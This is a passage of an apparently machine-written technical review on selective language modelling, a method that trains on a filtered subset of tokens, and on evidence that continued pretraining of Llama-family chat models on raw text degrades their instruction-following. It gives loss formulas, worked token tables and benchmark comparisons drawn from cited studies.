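# Selective language modelling in continued pretraining and the loss of instruction-following in Llama-family models

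## Chat models, continued pretraining and the Llama family

Continued pretraining is further training of an existing language model on raw text, usually from a new domain, language or period. In a variant called selective language modelling (SLM), the model still processes every token (a word or piece of one) but is trained to predict only some of them. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Training on mathematical text with SLM instead of ordinary continued pretraining raised average accuracy by 16.5 percentage points in a model with about one billion parameters and by 10.4 points in one with seven billion.

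Those models had never been trained to hold a conversation. A team that wants an assistant for its maintenance manuals might instead start with a Llama chat model, because it already answers questions, and continue its pretraining on the manuals with an SLM token filter. The model's score on a multiple-choice test about pumps and valves could rise. But when a technician asks for a summary in three bullet points, the model might produce another page of manual text, or repeat one sentence until it reaches the output length limit.

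No published study appears to have applied selective language modelling (SLM) to a Llama chat model and then checked whether it still followed instructions. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (Guerra, Paes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case without SLM's filter. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 17,000 Portuguese drilling reports using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With that addition at full strength, the model's answers about drilling were less similar to the reference answers than the untouched model's were, at every checkpoint. The researchers suspect interference with instruction-following, which is plausible, but they measured only similarity to the reference answers, so this remains an inference.

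### Next-token prediction and its loss

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Causal language modelling (CLM), the ordinary training objective, averages this over all N positions:

$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad L_{\text{CLM}} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}$$

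Here ℓ_i is the loss at position i, θ is the model's weights, x_i is the token at position i, and x_{<i} is all the tokens before it.

If a model gives the four tokens "the pump failed yesterday" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.01, their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 4.61, with an average of 1.73. The last token accounts for two thirds of the total loss. It may not be worth learning, since nothing earlier in the sentence could have determined whether the pump failed yesterday or on Monday. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and CLM includes "yesterday" in that average with the same weight as every other token. SLM averages over only a subset of tokens, which it selects by comparing the model's losses with those of a reference model. A token outside the subset still serves as context for later tokens, but its own loss is not counted.

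The CLM loss formula has no term for questions, answers or users. A model can therefore reach a very low loss on maintenance manuals by learning to continue their text, whether or not it can answer a user's questions about them.

### From base model to chat model

A model with only this kind of training is a base model. Base models are largely limited to completing text, according to *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026). A base model may well follow a question with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found that the original LLaMA 7B's most probable responses to instructions included repetitions of the prompt and fragments of LaTeX, the typesetting code of scientific papers.

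Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat model (also called an instruct model) by training it further on pairs of instructions and responses. The loss is the same negative logarithm, but only the response counts towards it (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025, *IKnow*). Chat models tuned this way have therefore already been trained with some tokens left out of the loss. Raw domain text usually has no such response, so the same rule cannot select its tokens. Developers commonly add a further stage that optimises the model on human preferences, but the gains from instruction tuning alone can be large. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions, performed substantially better than GPT-3 on tasks given without examples.

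Chat models also depend on a chat template, a fixed format for presenting a conversation to the model. Special tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. Templates differ from model to model. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25* (Thomas, 2025) contrasts the Llama 2 format, which has separate markers for user and bot, with that of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned LLaMA. Alpaca's format puts plain headings over one instruction and one response, so it suits a single exchange better than a chat.

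The chat template is stored in a separate file from the weights. For a comparison in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), the researchers copied the template file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct onto the base model without changing the weights. The base model then received prompts in chat format although it had no chat training. Conversely, continued pretraining can leave the template file intact but change how the model responds to it.

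A chat model ends its answer by generating the template's end-of-turn token, and the software stops generation when that token appears. Ordinary domain text does not contain the token. If continued pretraining lowers its probability at the point where an answer is complete, the model is more likely to keep generating text.

Meta publishes base and chat versions of its Llama models, and teams fairly often choose to continue pretraining the chat version. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) reports this for a 70-billion-parameter model. Teams start from the chat version because its tuning is hard to repeat. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, put the number of hand-annotated examples used to tune the Llama 3 instruct models at 10 million, and outsiders do not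 have that data.

A rough version of instruction-following takes much less training. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) reports that training on responses alone, without instructions, was enough to produce it. Training on a narrow domain such as poetry was also enough, and the resulting model could write recipes on request. The paper's hypothesis is that very simple changes to a base model's output probabilities suffice. The experiments did not test whether equally simple changes could undo the behaviour.

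### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a model on something new sharply reduces an ability it already had. It can happen because old and new abilities share the same weights. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly a model's output depends on each weight, a quantity called Fisher information. After continued pretraining on documents chosen without regard to this quantity, for instance by their loss, Fisher information had dropped in the weights where it had been highest, while the weights that had mattered little stayed much the same. This suggests that training on the new text overwrites weights the model was already using and leaves spare capacity unused.

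A model that performs poorly may still have the underlying ability. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model loses its alignment with a task but keeps the knowledge the task requires, so the loss is recoverable. A chat model that answers a question with a page of manual text might be in that state or might have lost more, and we can't tell which from one bad answer.

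### How a test can miss the damage

A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt puts a few worked examples before it. This turns the task into continuing a pattern, which base models can do. The examples also show what an answer should look like. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), adding one or three examples brought models' output closer to the required format.

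The scores that Jindal and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B before any continued pretraining show how well examples in the prompt can hide the difference between a base model and its chat version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the base model scored 62.1% and the chat model 63.8% with five examples in the prompt. On IFEval, a zero-shot test of instruction-following, the base model scored 9.1% and the chat model 35.3%. A chat model could in principle revert most of the way to its base model with little change in its MMLU score. Examples don't always hide the difference, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the base model scored 49.6% and the chat model 75.1%, also with five examples.

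Few-shot scores can improve while instruction-following gets worse. Irsoy (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, found this in several model families after reducing the strength of instruction tuning by interpolating between the base and chat models. A rise in few-shot domain scores is therefore weak evidence that a chat model still follows instructions well.

Some tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the candidate answers and count the most probable as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *LESA* (2025), a study of enlarging models with extra layers, used this scoring for its continually pretrained models because they lacked instruction-following. The method is sensible for measuring knowledge, but it doesn't penalise a model that cannot end an answer.

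Tests of generated answers can also mislead, because a judge may reward style. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen chat models to German medicine and had another model judge their answers. The judge's preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The early gains in preference were largely stylistic. The group merged each adapted model with its original to preserve instruction-following, so the results show how domain scores change but provide little evidence about damage to instruction-following.

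IFEval avoids several of these problems. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as keeping to a word limit, including a given keyword, answering entirely in one language or using no commas. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes formatting marks or the first or last line, so an opening pleasantry need not cause a failure. Both the strict and loose scores can be given as the share of individual instructions followed or the share of prompts with every instruction followed. The Llama 3 figures above are strict scores of the second kind.

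IFEval measures something that knowledge tests do not. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), methods for selecting training data improved scores on knowledge and answer quality without a matching gain on IFEval. However, IFEval does not check whether an answer is true or sensible, so one sentence repeated fifty times can satisfy a request for at least 400 words. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most tests of this type are still centred on English, which makes them less useful to anyone adapting a model to another language.

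Test results also depend on the decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. The choice matters most for repetition, because a loop that occurs under greedy decoding may never occur under sampling.

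Models without instruction tuning tend to repeat themselves. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found far more repetition in the base Llama 2 7B than in the chat version, with both English and Chinese prompts. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which concerns a model outside the Llama family, 46% of the answers from a version without post-training repeated an eight-token sequence. That version also failed to follow the style guide in its system prompt. Both of the technician's complaints would fit a chat model that has become more like its base model, but this remains a hypothesis about SLM.

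### The Llama family and the two questions

"Llama-family" here covers Meta's Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, their chat versions, and TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model from a separate group that copies the Llama architecture. The experiments mostly use the smaller models, with one to eight billion parameters. Researchers in this area were still using such models in late 2026, when Zhao and colleagues tested their method on TinyLlama and Llama 3.1 8B, and Guerra and colleagues worked with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

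Lin and colleagues ran their main SLM experiments on TinyLlama and on Mistral 7B, which is outside the Llama family. Both were base models, so they had little instruction-following ability to lose. The tests used few-shot prompts or followed a round of fine-tuning, which made them poorly suited to detecting any loss.

The technician's experience mixes two possible sources of damage: continuing to pretrain a chat model on raw text, and leaving some of the tokens out of the loss. Measuring them separately takes three models: the untouched chat model, a copy trained on the domain text with CLM, and a copy trained on the same text with SLM and otherwise identical settings. If they scored 70, 55 and 50 on IFEval (invented numbers), continued pretraining would account for 15 points of the drop and the token filter for 5. The second figure could also be negative, because a filter that removes much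 of the text's effect on the weights might protect the chat model. SLM would then do less damage than CLM.

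## How selective language modelling chooses its training tokens

The token filter in that comparison needs a rule for deciding which tokens count towards the loss. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of *Rho-1*, introduced the original rule. It favours tokens that a second model, trained on the kind of text the developers want, predicts better than the model being trained does.

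### From curated text to a loss mask

The developers first collect a fairly small dataset that represents what the finished model should be good at. They then train a copy of the base model on it with ordinary CLM to produce the reference model. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model for three passes over 0.5 billion tokens, combining synthetic text from GPT models with manually curated data.

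The reference model then scores the much larger corpus intended for continued pretraining. Its loss on token i is

$$r_i = -\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The reference model's weights no longer change, so in principle a team can compute these losses once and store them. The model in training processes the same text and has its own loss ℓ_i on each token, as in the CLM formula. The excess loss is the difference between the two:

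$$e_i = \ell_i - r_i = \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

An excess loss of 2.0 means that the reference model gave the actual token about 7.4 times the probability that the model in training gave it (e² ≈ 7.4). At zero the models do equally well, and below zero the reference model does worse. The training software ranks the tokens in each batch by excess loss, keeps the top k% and averages the loss over those:

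$$L_{\text{SLM}} = \frac{1}{N \cdot k\%} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\ell_i$$

The mask m_i is 1 for a kept token and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by the number of kept tokens instead of N, so each kept token has more weight than under CLM (1.67 times as much when k is 60%).

The method ranks tokens again in every batch. Once the model being trained matches the reference model on some kind of token, the excess loss on those tokens is close to zero and other tokens move up the ranking. In the main experiments, both models started from the same base model, so at the first step the excess loss reflects only what training on the curated data changed in the reference model. The choice of curated data therefore indirectly determines what the model will learn from the large corpus.

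Lin and colleagues note that SLM's formula is mathematically identical to that of RHO-LOSS, an earlier method (2022) that selects whole training examples for small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. RHO-LOSS trains its second model on a random held-out sample, whereas SLM uses curated text, which adds a preference for one kind of text over another.

### Ten tokens by hand

The invented losses below show the rule at work on a batch of ten tokens with k = 60%.

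| Token | Training loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.05 | −0.05 | no |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | yes |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | no |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | no |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |

The six kept tokens have a total training loss of 8.3, so the SLM loss is 8.3 / 6 = 1.38. The CLM loss would average all ten tokens, giving 17.45 / 10 = 1.75. The two averages cover different tokens, so the lower SLM loss doesn't mean the model is better.

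The filter drops tokens 1 and 6 because both models predict them very easily, and tokens 4 and 9 because both predict them very poorly, even though tokens 4 and 9 make up just over half of the CLM loss. It would probably drop "yesterday" in the earlier sentence about the pump for the same reason, and it might also drop a rare part number in a maintenance manual. If the curated data didn't help the reference model predict the part number, the filter treats it like noise, even though a technician might want the model to learn it.

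Token 10 has an excess loss of only 0.1, but the filter keeps it because it must select six tokens. The selection ratio is fixed, so the filter keeps 60% of the tokens in every batch and drops the other 40%, however good or bad the text is.

### What ordinary training does to individual tokens

The case for dropping tokens began with a study of causal language modelling (CLM). Lin and colleagues continued TinyLlama's pretraining on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens. At each checkpoint they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens, then fitted a straight line to each token's losses over the run.

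A token counted as improving if its loss line fell by more than 0.2, and as worsening if it rose by more than 0.2. The remaining tokens counted as already learned if they finished at or below the average loss, and as persistently hard if they finished above it. Of all the tokens, 51% were already learned, 26% improved, 12% got worse and 11% stayed hard. The shares for Mistral 7B were similar, at 51%, 28%, 13% and 8%.

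The losses of many tokens also kept fluctuating. Lin and colleagues inspected some of these tokens and found that most came from chaotic text containing custom symbols, gibberish, timetables or bibliographic references. Others were common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in normal prose, and Lin and colleagues thought the fluctuation there might be harmless.

Ordinary causal language modelling (CLM) clearly lowered the loss on only about a quarter of the tokens. That is a reason to look for a better way to train, but it doesn't show that the other three quarters can safely be left out of the loss. CLM kept the already-learned tokens in the loss throughout, so we can't tell from the study whether the model would have continued to predict them well if they had been left out.

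### The mathematics runs

In the main test, TinyLlama and Mistral 7B each processed 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, once with CLM and once with SLM. The selection ratio was 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, so the SLM loss covered 9 billion and 10.5 billion tokens respectively. All the scores below come from few-shot prompts with step-by-step worked examples. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

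| Model and test | Before (%) | After CLM (%) | After SLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, average of nine tests | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 2.9 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| TinyLlama, MMLU-STEM | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B, average of nine tests | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 41.2 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-STEM | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.6 |

These differences are large for a change to the loss alone, and SLM matched the CLM runs' accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. Both models improved by more than 23 points over CLM on GSM8K but by 2 points or less on MMLU-STEM.

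The SLM runs differed from the CLM runs in the mask, but they also benefited, through the reference model, from half a billion tokens of curated mathematics that the CLM runs never processed. A stricter CLM baseline would also have trained directly on those tokens, but the results tables don't include one.

A variant called self-reference gives some idea of how much the curated text mattered. Here Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, so no better text was involved. They also replaced excess loss with simpler scores. One was the reference model's own loss, with high-loss tokens dropped. The other was the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

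$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. On six mathematics tests, CLM averaged 21.5%. Keeping the 70% of tokens with the lowest reference loss gave 23.9%, and selecting 70% by entropy gave 23.0%. Training on only the tokens that passed both filters, about 60% of the total, gave the best average, 24.8%. On Proof-Pile-2, a larger corpus that contains OpenWebMath, the same approach raised the average from 24.7% to 26.5%.

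The main SLM run on TinyLlama averaged 44.1% on the same six tests. Removing noisy tokens without using curated text raised the average by about 3 points, while the full method raised it by about 23. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from steering the model towards the curated data.

The gap between the SLM and CLM models narrowed after fine-tuning on 69,000 examples of solving problems with a code interpreter. The SLM version of TinyLlama averaged 56.9% on seven tests and the CLM version 50.7%. For Mistral, the figures were 75.3% and 72.6%. These tests differ from the earlier ones, but the narrower gap would make sense if fine-tuning taught the CLM models some of what the SLM models had already learned.

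Only one run used a model from Meta. Lin and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama 2 7B base model on OpenWebMath, with TinyLlama as the reference model, to test whether a small model could guide a larger one. The average score rose from 43.5% with CLM to 44.4% with SLM, but MMLU-STEM fell from 41.6% to 38.2%, so the run is weak support for the method at best. The method is simplest to apply when both models use the same tokenizer; otherwise a team has to align the two vocabularies before subtracting one loss from the other.

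### The general run and its instruction data

Lin and colleagues also trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general web text, code and mathematics in a 6:3:1 ratio. SLM beat CLM by an average of 6.8 points on 15 benchmarks. The gain was 28.2 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MMLU, but only 0.2 to 1.4 on WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense. Excluding GSM8K, the average gain is 5.3 points.

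The reference model for this run was trained on 1.9 billion tokens of open datasets, including the instruction-tuning collections Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5. The filter therefore favoured tokens in web text and code that a model with some instruction training predicts better than a base model does. This may help explain why gains were larger on some question-answering tests than on common-sense ones, although no experiment isolated the effect of the instruction data.

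Differences between reference models also complicate any conclusion about chat models. An SLM run might affect a chat model differently if its reference model was trained on instructions than if it was trained only on maintenance manuals. The term "SLM" alone does not specify which kind of reference model a team used.

### How many tokens to keep

To choose the selection ratio, Lin and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens at ratios from 40% to 100%. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, was highest at about 60%.

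When the self-reference runs used reference loss to score tokens, average accuracy stayed between 23.0% and 23.9% at every selection ratio from 60% to 90%, then fell to 20.7% at 50%. When they used entropy, accuracy at 50% fell to 19.8%. Both results are below the 21.5% of CLM, so discarding half the tokens was worse than training on all of them.

These ratios suit few-shot mathematics in small base models, and the best ratio for a chat model could be different.

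### Loss on the discarded tokens

Over 4 billion training tokens, SLM lowered the loss on selected tokens further than CLM did. SLM also did better on MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions and answers used as a proxy for downstream tasks. MetaMath is not a fully independent test, because the paper cites the same work as a source of synthetic text for the reference model.

The loss on unselected tokens rose significantly under SLM, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. They observed no harm from it, such as biases, but suggest that adding a general pretraining loss on text and code might prevent overfitting to the reference model's domain.

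The paper also argues that learning the unselected tokens is harmful, since few-shot accuracy was higher at checkpoints where the loss on those tokens was higher. This is weak evidence, because both quantities changed as training went on and would be correlated even if the rising loss had no effect on accuracy.

The discarded tokens were, on average, much harder than the selected ones. At the checkpoints in that analysis, the mean loss was roughly 3.6 on discarded tokens and 0.9 on selected ones. These averages don't show how the filter treated easy tokens, such as the punctuation and line breaks that give text its form, and many of those could be among the discarded tokens.

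### What the experiments did not measure

Llama 2 7B, TinyLlama and Mistral 7B all started as base models, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model follows a zero-shot request about format or length. Lin and colleagues released two base models and two fine-tuned versions that solve problems with a code interpreter, but no chat model.

Because of a limited budget, Lin and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens. They suggest that very large models might learn by themselves to focus on useful data, in which case SLM would help them less. They also propose, but did not try, training a reference model to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so that the filter would favour text with those qualities.

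### Selecting tokens without a reference model

Some methods avoid the expense of curated data and a second model. In Efficient Selective Language Modeling (*ESLM*; Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025), the model being trained scores its own training text. ESLM first runs each batch through only the model's first few layers and drops the sequences with the lowest average scores. The full model then processes the remaining sequences, and the loss covers only their highest-scoring tokens.

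Bal and colleagues score each token by its loss or by the entropy of the model's prediction. They set the cut-off at a quantile of the scores in the batch, which they connect to "value-at-risk", a measure from finance. With its parameter α at 0.1, the filter keeps the highest-scoring 90% of tokens in the remaining sequences. They found the best balance of compute and quality with α between 0.1 and 0.2. An adaptive version changes α during training, keeping more tokens when the hard ones become harder and fewer when the model improves on them.

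Of the ten tokens in the table, a filter that kept the six with the highest training losses would choose tokens 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which have an average loss of 2.78. These include the two that SLM rejects as too hard. Without a reference model, a high loss shows only that the model predicts a token badly, not whether a better prediction is possible.

The self-reference variant of SLM discards high-entropy tokens as probable noise, whereas ESLM keeps them as the most informative. Both methods improved on CLM in their own tests. These results can both hold because the settings differ. ESLM trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, when many high-entropy tokens are still learnable, while SLM continued training models that had already processed a great deal of text. Continued pretraining of a Llama chat model is closer to the SLM setting.

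Bal and colleagues tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With 124 million parameters, ESLM needed 16% less computation than CLM to reach the same validation loss. Most of the saving came from discarding whole sequences, which saved 15% by itself, while token selection alone saved 2%. Discarding tokens at random required about four times as much computation as CLM. When the researchers replaced about 5% of the target tokens with random ones, ESLM still saved 5.4%, and when they replaced about 10%, it saved 5.8%.

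Their version of Rho-1 needed 12% more computation than CLM. This is a poor test of the original method's accuracy, because the reference models were ordinary GPT-2 models with no curated training, but it does illustrate how much computation a second model adds. The 124-million-parameter model took 5.3 hours to train with CLM, 9.9 to 11.7 with ESLM and 17.9 with Rho-1. Current hardware handles the irregular computation of selective training less efficiently. Lin and colleagues describe SLM as adding no overhead during pretraining. They count 9 billion training tokens instead of 15 billion, but the model still has to process all 15 billion.

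ESLM had little effect on downstream accuracy. Across nine benchmarks, the 124-million-parameter models averaged 39.4% and 39.0% with the two versions of ESLM and 38.5% with CLM. Among the 774-million-parameter models trained on the same data, Rho-1 scored slightly higher than the others, at 44.0%, and CLM scored 43.8%.

### Methods from 2026

A fixed reference model becomes less useful as the model in training catches up with it, because the excess losses no longer separate tokens well. At regular intervals, *BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) copies the current model, trains the copy for a few steps on a mixture of validation data and selected training tokens, and uses it as the new reference model. The method is otherwise the same as SLM.

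BLADE also gives excess loss a firmer justification. It starts from the goal of choosing the training tokens that will give the finished model the lowest validation loss. Solving that problem exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, but an approximation leads back to excess loss. The convergence proof covers selection from the whole dataset at once, not the batch-by-batch version used in the experiments. In those experiments, BLADE consistently outperformed the existing selection methods it was compared with. BLADE uses validation data in place of SLM's curated dataset, so for a chat model it matters whether that data includes any conversations.

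Some of the same researchers later studied when the gains from selection last. In *Advancement or Acceleration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between selection that raises the best performance a model can reach and selection that only helps it reach that performance sooner. They show mathematically that selection can raise the best performance only if the unfiltered training data differs from the target in a way that selection can correct. If the data already matches the target, any benefit shrinks as training continues.

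They propose a check that a team can run before building a filter. It takes an ordinary CLM run and compares the model's loss on target text with its loss on training text. Some texts are simply harder to predict than others, so the check subtracts the same difference for an independent model:

$$\Delta = \left| \left(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{CLM}} - \left(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{independent}} \right|$$

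In their experiments, gains lasted when Δ was clearly above zero and tended to fade when it was near zero. A value near zero does not guarantee that gains will fade, because two kinds of text can differ and still have the same average loss. The Rho-1 results fit this pattern fairly well, since mathematical web pages contain a lot besides worked solutions, and SLM gained most when curated mathematics defined the target.

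Researchers have also used token selection in fine-tuning, as in *ssToken* (2025), and in pretraining to remove abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained classifiers to label medical tokens and filtered those tokens out of the pretraining data. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to other abilities than filtering out whole documents. In their largest models, the filter effectively multiplied the compute needed to learn medical text by 7,000. The models could still be trained for alignment in the medical domain.

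## How continued pretraining erodes instruction-following

Judging how SLM's token filter affects a chat model requires knowing how continued pretraining affects it with the ordinary loss on every token. The most direct evidence for a Llama model comes from Jindal and colleagues, who trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on the same news articles and ran the same tests before and after.

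### Llama 3 8B after a billion tokens of news

They scraped about two million articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, so that the text would be new to the models. The articles averaged 650 tokens. Each training sequence of 4,096 tokens held several of them, and a mask stopped the model from using one article to predict the next. Both versions of the model trained on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of this text, with these results (all in %):

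| Test | Chat, before | Chat, 100M | Chat, 500M | Chat, 1B | Base, before | Base, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K, lenient | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 39.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
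| ARC-Easy | 81.5 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | 75.8 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| WinoGrande | 71.7 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| PIQA | 78.6 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 43.9 | 47.4 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more reasoning, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

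The chat model lost 12.8 points on IFEval, about half of its original lead over the base model. Nearly half of that loss came in the first 100 million tokens. The other three IFEval scores, which use loose marking or count instructions individually, fell by 12 to 14 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score in the table has a sampling error of about two points. The total drop is far larger, but the drop from 29.2% to 26.8% could be due to chance.

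The two GSM8K scores distinguish wrong answers from wrongly formatted ones. Strict marking accepts a correct number only in the format of the worked examples, while lenient marking also accepts it in other forms. The chat model's two scores were almost identical before training but 12.6 points apart after a billion tokens. On roughly one problem in eight, the trained model reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong form, even with five correctly formatted examples in the prompt. The lenient score fell by 7 points, so the model's arithmetic or reasoning also got worse.

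Base models can lose a format too. The base model's strict GSM8K score dropped from 49.2% to 34.0% after 100 million tokens, then recovered to 39.0%. Jindal and colleagues describe the base model's degradation as minimal, which is true of its average over all the tests (51.6% before, 51.4% after) but not of this score. The chat model's average fell from 62.9% to 58.0%.

The chat model's scores clearly fell on IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which all require it to write an answer. The other benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, and on those its scores stayed level or rose, except for a two-point drop on ARC-Easy. A team that tracked only MMLU would have seen a 1.7-point improvement. The written tests also demand more reasoning, so the need to write may not fully explain the difference.

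None of the tests covered the news, so the experiment measured the harm from the training but not its benefit. The paper also includes Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, but only to test whether chat abilities can be transferred from one model to another.

### From no damage to collapse in Llama 3.2 3B

Zhang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the documents behind two question-answering tests, then asked it the questions. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. On RepliQA, a test built from about 3,000 news-style articles, the score fell from 34.7 to 0.2 when training updated all the weights. Even a wrong answer usually shares some words with the right one, so a score of 0.2 suggests that the model had stopped producing answers.

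With LoRA, the same training on the same articles raised the score to 37.2. On SciQAG, which used only 50 scientific papers, training all the weights barely changed the score, from 39.5 to 39.4. Ordinary next-token training on raw text can therefore ruin a chat model or do it no visible harm. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose the learning rate (the size of each weight update) separately for each case, so the results don't show what made the difference.

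### Why raw text changes chat behaviour

A news article has no user turn, reply or chat-template tokens, so the training loss never covers the point where an answer should begin or end. If an update makes the model worse at those points, the loss doesn't rise, so later updates don't directly correct the error.

The updates reach chat behaviour anyway, because the model uses the same weights for news and for conversation. Suppose that training has changed the weights by a small amount δ. The loss on good chat answers then changes by approximately

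$$\Delta L_{\text{chat}} \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here g is the gradient of the chat loss, which gives its slope in each direction, and H describes how that slope changes. Developers usually stop tuning a chat model when further small steps bring little improvement, so g is close to zero. The second term then dominates, and near a minimum it can't be negative. Any movement in a direction that matters to chat behaviour raises the chat loss, and doubling the distance roughly quadruples the increase. This is a standard approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the preference training that many chat models also receive.

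Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a base model and its chat version have very similar weights, so a modest shift separates a model that follows instructions from one that mostly doesn't. They suspected that training on raw text would interfere with that shift, so they trained two versions of their LoRA adapter. They trained one directly on the chat model. They trained the other on the base model and then attached it to the chat model.

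Heavy continued pretraining can change a model's weights much more than additional training on reasoning does. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the weight change as a percentage of the size of the original weights. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a code model made by continuing the pretraining of a general base model, and 0.6% and 1.8% for two chat models with additional training on reasoning.

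At the start of training on unfamiliar text, the loss on that text is high and the updates that reduce it are large, while little in the data reinforces the model's old abilities. This would fit the steep early fall in the IFEval scores.

### The stability gap

Researchers had already seen image classifiers abruptly get worse at old tasks at the start of training on a new one and then recover, a pattern they named the stability gap. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found a similar drop and recovery in language models. They continued pretraining two models on medical text: OpenLlama 3B, an open reproduction of Llama, for 50 billion tokens, and TinyLlama. They measured zero-shot accuracy on four sets of medical questions every 5 billion tokens.

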